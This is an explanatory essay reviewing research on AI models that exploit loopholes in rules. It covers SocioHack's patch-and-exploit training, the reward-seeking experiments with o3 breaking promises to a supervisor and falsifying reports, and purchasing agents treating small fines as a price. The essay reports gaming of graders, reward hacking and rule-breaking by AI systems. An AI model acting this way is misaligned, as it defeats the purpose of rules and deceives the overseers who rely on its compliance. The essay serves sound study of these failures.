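The untrained model's plans already included many of these loopholes. The table shows the share of known loopholes that Qwen3-30B-A3B matched with 60 plans per system.

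| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no new patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Untrained, new patches each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Trained, new patches each round | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training and patches together improved the model's performance on real regulations by only 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better. A model trained only on the real regulations did better still on both kinds of planted loophole. It beat direct training by more than 15 points, although that figure comes from the best of several saved versions.

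On the real regulations, the untrained model scored 11 points lower when it saw each new patch. The trained model also saw the patches, and it found more loopholes than the untrained model did with or without them. This suggests that training helps a model get past patches. But Liu and colleagues did not train a model without patches, so they can't show how much the patches themselves pushed the trained model towards similar strategies.

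The model's training data probably also described many of the real loopholes. In the drug-patent system, the first patch closed the gap that Congress had closed in 2003. Later patches restricted payments that keep generic competitors off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. The patches after that followed proposals that Congress had still not passed in 2026. Liu and colleagues present this as the model retracing the history of the law, but the order of the patches could equally reflect how much people have written about each reform.

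Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each plan matched an amendment. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, whereas two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83. Three of its seven errors involved plans that complied with the amendment, for example by removing consent boxes that a website had ticked in advance. The matching can also be loose. They credit one airline plan with nine of the ten amendments in its system, partly because it recommends comparing total costs including fuel surcharges, although any careful traveller might do that.

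The outcomes are also simulated. Human checkers accepted the simulator's reading of a plan about 90% of the time, but an accurate reading doesn't mean the plan would work on a real airline or tax office. Liu and colleagues so treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage.

The researchers also tested two safeguards, refusal and self-review. Models often refused blunt requests to hack a system, but they almost never refused requests for a high score, even though the resulting plans exploited loopholes. When the researchers asked the model to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them. It flagged those with obvious legal or ethical problems but tended to miss those that relied on vague procedures or on how several rules interact.

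Liu and colleagues did not instruct the model to respect the purpose of the rules. Such an instruction might have changed the results considerably, since one sentence about fairness almost eliminated fraud in Erlei and Meub's repair market. Liu and colleagues also did not test the largest commercial models, which could find more loopholes but might be better at recognising when a plan defeats a rule's purpose.

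### Penalties twenty times as large

The scoring criteria already included penalties. In a system about social media, for example, a plan lost 10 points if the platform removed a post and 100 if it suspended the account. Liu and colleagues multiplied all these penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole, but the share of amendments matched barely changed.

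Suppose one plan gains 300 points but gets the account suspended one time in five, while a close variant gains 250 points and never gets it suspended.

| Size of penalty | Suspension costs | First plan's average score | Variant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 250 |
| Normal | 100 | 280 | 250 |
| 20 times normal | 2,000 | −100 | 250 |

The largest penalty makes the model prefer the variant. If both plans exploit the same gap in the rules, the loophole survives.

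The reward formula may also have weakened the penalties. Because it depends mainly on how the six plans rank, a plan that comes last with −2,000 points gets the same reward as one that comes last with −1. A penalty affects the reward only when it changes the order of the plans or whether one of them sets a new record. A real company loses more money when a fine is larger, so the flat result may not carry over to fines on real companies.

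*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a more direct penalty, which applies whenever the trainers detect the cheating itself. The trainers don't have to list bad outcomes in advance, but they must know during training which answers are cheating. They may be able to check this in a coding exercise. A regulator who could tell at once which plans defeat the purpose of a rule would need to patch it much less.

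### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the systems based on real regulations.

| System | Loopholes found | Patches | Round with the best score (first = 0) | Amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
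| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes, but many patches changed the wording of its plans more than the way they worked. If a patch bans "booking fees" above 5% of a ticket's price, a plan can comply by charging a "processing fee" instead, and the buyer pays just as much. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in the drug-patent and credit-card systems, where later plans kept the basic exploit and adapted it to the new rules. They do not count how many plans did this.

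The patches did have an effect. In the airline and credit-card systems, the best score came in the first or second round, and no later plan matched it. In the last round, one of the six plans for the airline system (17%) passed the checks, and none passed in the other four systems. The patches may have closed almost every loophole the model could think of, or the model may have struggled to follow as many as 58 patches at once. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and loophole-finding do not settle down, but a last round in which nearly every plan failed only weakly supports that.

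The salary cap, which limits what basketball teams can pay their players, is the system most like a price cap. It produced the fewest loopholes, 12 in 100 rounds. Either its rules leave fewer ways around them or the model had learned less about basketball contracts.

### Siding with the grader

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. A model can earn that reward by learning to do what its developers want or by learning to work out what the grader checks. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

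*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

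| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% is close to its rate before it saw any documents. Learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty therefore made little difference, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

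Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more often with the grader against users, leadership or the law. When a conflict did not involve the grader, the models' behaviour changed much less over training. In a separate test, they compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one model, the grader's preference shifted coding style by 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For another, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the other.

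For a model like this, a new patch is mainly information about what the grader will check next. That would explain why a model adapts to a patch's wording and ignores its purpose. But the link to SocioHack is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not use changing rules, and their evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks.

### Purchasing agents and a small fine

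The plans in SocioHack earned a reward only if they obeyed the written rules, but an AI agent can also break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant, asking each to choose a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation covered purchases over $1,000 from suppliers without an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver.

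Okamoto and colleagues varied how firmly the company's legal department worded the rule and what the department told the agents about enforcement. The table shows how often the agents chose a certified supplier, averaged over the twelve models.

| Wording | No fine mentioned | $2,400 fine, audit unlikely | $4,800 fine, audit possible | $7,200 fine, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified suppliers required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
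| Regulation mentioned neutrally | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Certified suppliers optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Individual models ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across all these conditions. That range makes the agents look more prone to breaking the rule than they were, because in a third of the conditions they were told they did not have to follow it. When the company clearly required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

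Adding the small fine to that clear requirement lowered compliance, mostly in three models. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, Gemma 4 from 100% to 48% and GLM 4.7 Flash from 83% to 62%. Five models stayed at 100%. When the company called the rule optional, the same small fine raised average compliance, because the agents had almost no reason to choose a certified supplier until doing so could help them avoid a possible fine.

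Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for extra childcare. A purchasing agent can reason in the same way. The researchers assume that an "unlikely" audit has a one-in-five chance of happening, so a $2,400 fine costs $480 on average, while using the cheapest supplier saves $2,400.

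The small fine always came with a statement that an audit was unlikely, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fine from that of weak enforcement. The wording results only slightly support the price explanation. With the medium fine and neutral wording, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the company called the payment a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge". But it complied 60% of the time with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial, and each figure comes from about 25 attempts.

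Most of the agents' violations were easy to see. In 96% of them, the agent mentioned the rule in its explanation, often arguing that the saving was worth the risk. An auditor could also check the supplier's certificate. A plan that exploits a loophole is harder to catch because it breaks no rule.

### Prices and closed options

A penalty makes the forbidden option more expensive but leaves it available. In the toner example, with a one-in-five chance of an audit, the fine would have to exceed $12,000 to make buying from the cheapest supplier unprofitable. Penalties can still work if they are high enough, as in the earlier housing-code example.

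If the company's ordering system rejects every uncertified supplier, the agent has no fine to weigh against the saving. The patches in SocioHack worked this way during training. A plan that broke a patch got no reward, even if it would otherwise have earned thousands of points, so the model could never gain by breaking one.

But closing one option can leave similar ones open. The toner rule applies only to purchases over $1,000, so a buyer that could choose the size of its orders might keep each one below that amount. Okamoto and colleagues' agents could choose only the supplier, so their experiment shows rule-breaking but not displacement.

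A patch can also create new options. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that played a naval wargame in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made swapping slower, but by Lenat's account their changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

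Patching can succeed when the designers control the whole environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes coding tasks in which models found the published solution instead of working out their own. The developers had an AI agent search for ways to cheat, closed the loopholes it found and repeated this until it found no more in any environment. This was possible because they could remove leftover files and other routes to the answer. A more capable agent might still find a route that theirs missed.

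According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), designers can usually fix such gaps in the environment by adding constraints, but they generally have to rewrite a flawed reward. SocioHack's patches added constraints but left the scoring criteria unchanged, so the model still had the same incentive to look for the next loophole.

Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A purchasing agent that can order only from two certified suppliers on a list cannot get around the rule by finding a third, but it also cannot use a cheaper certified supplier until somebody adds it to the list.
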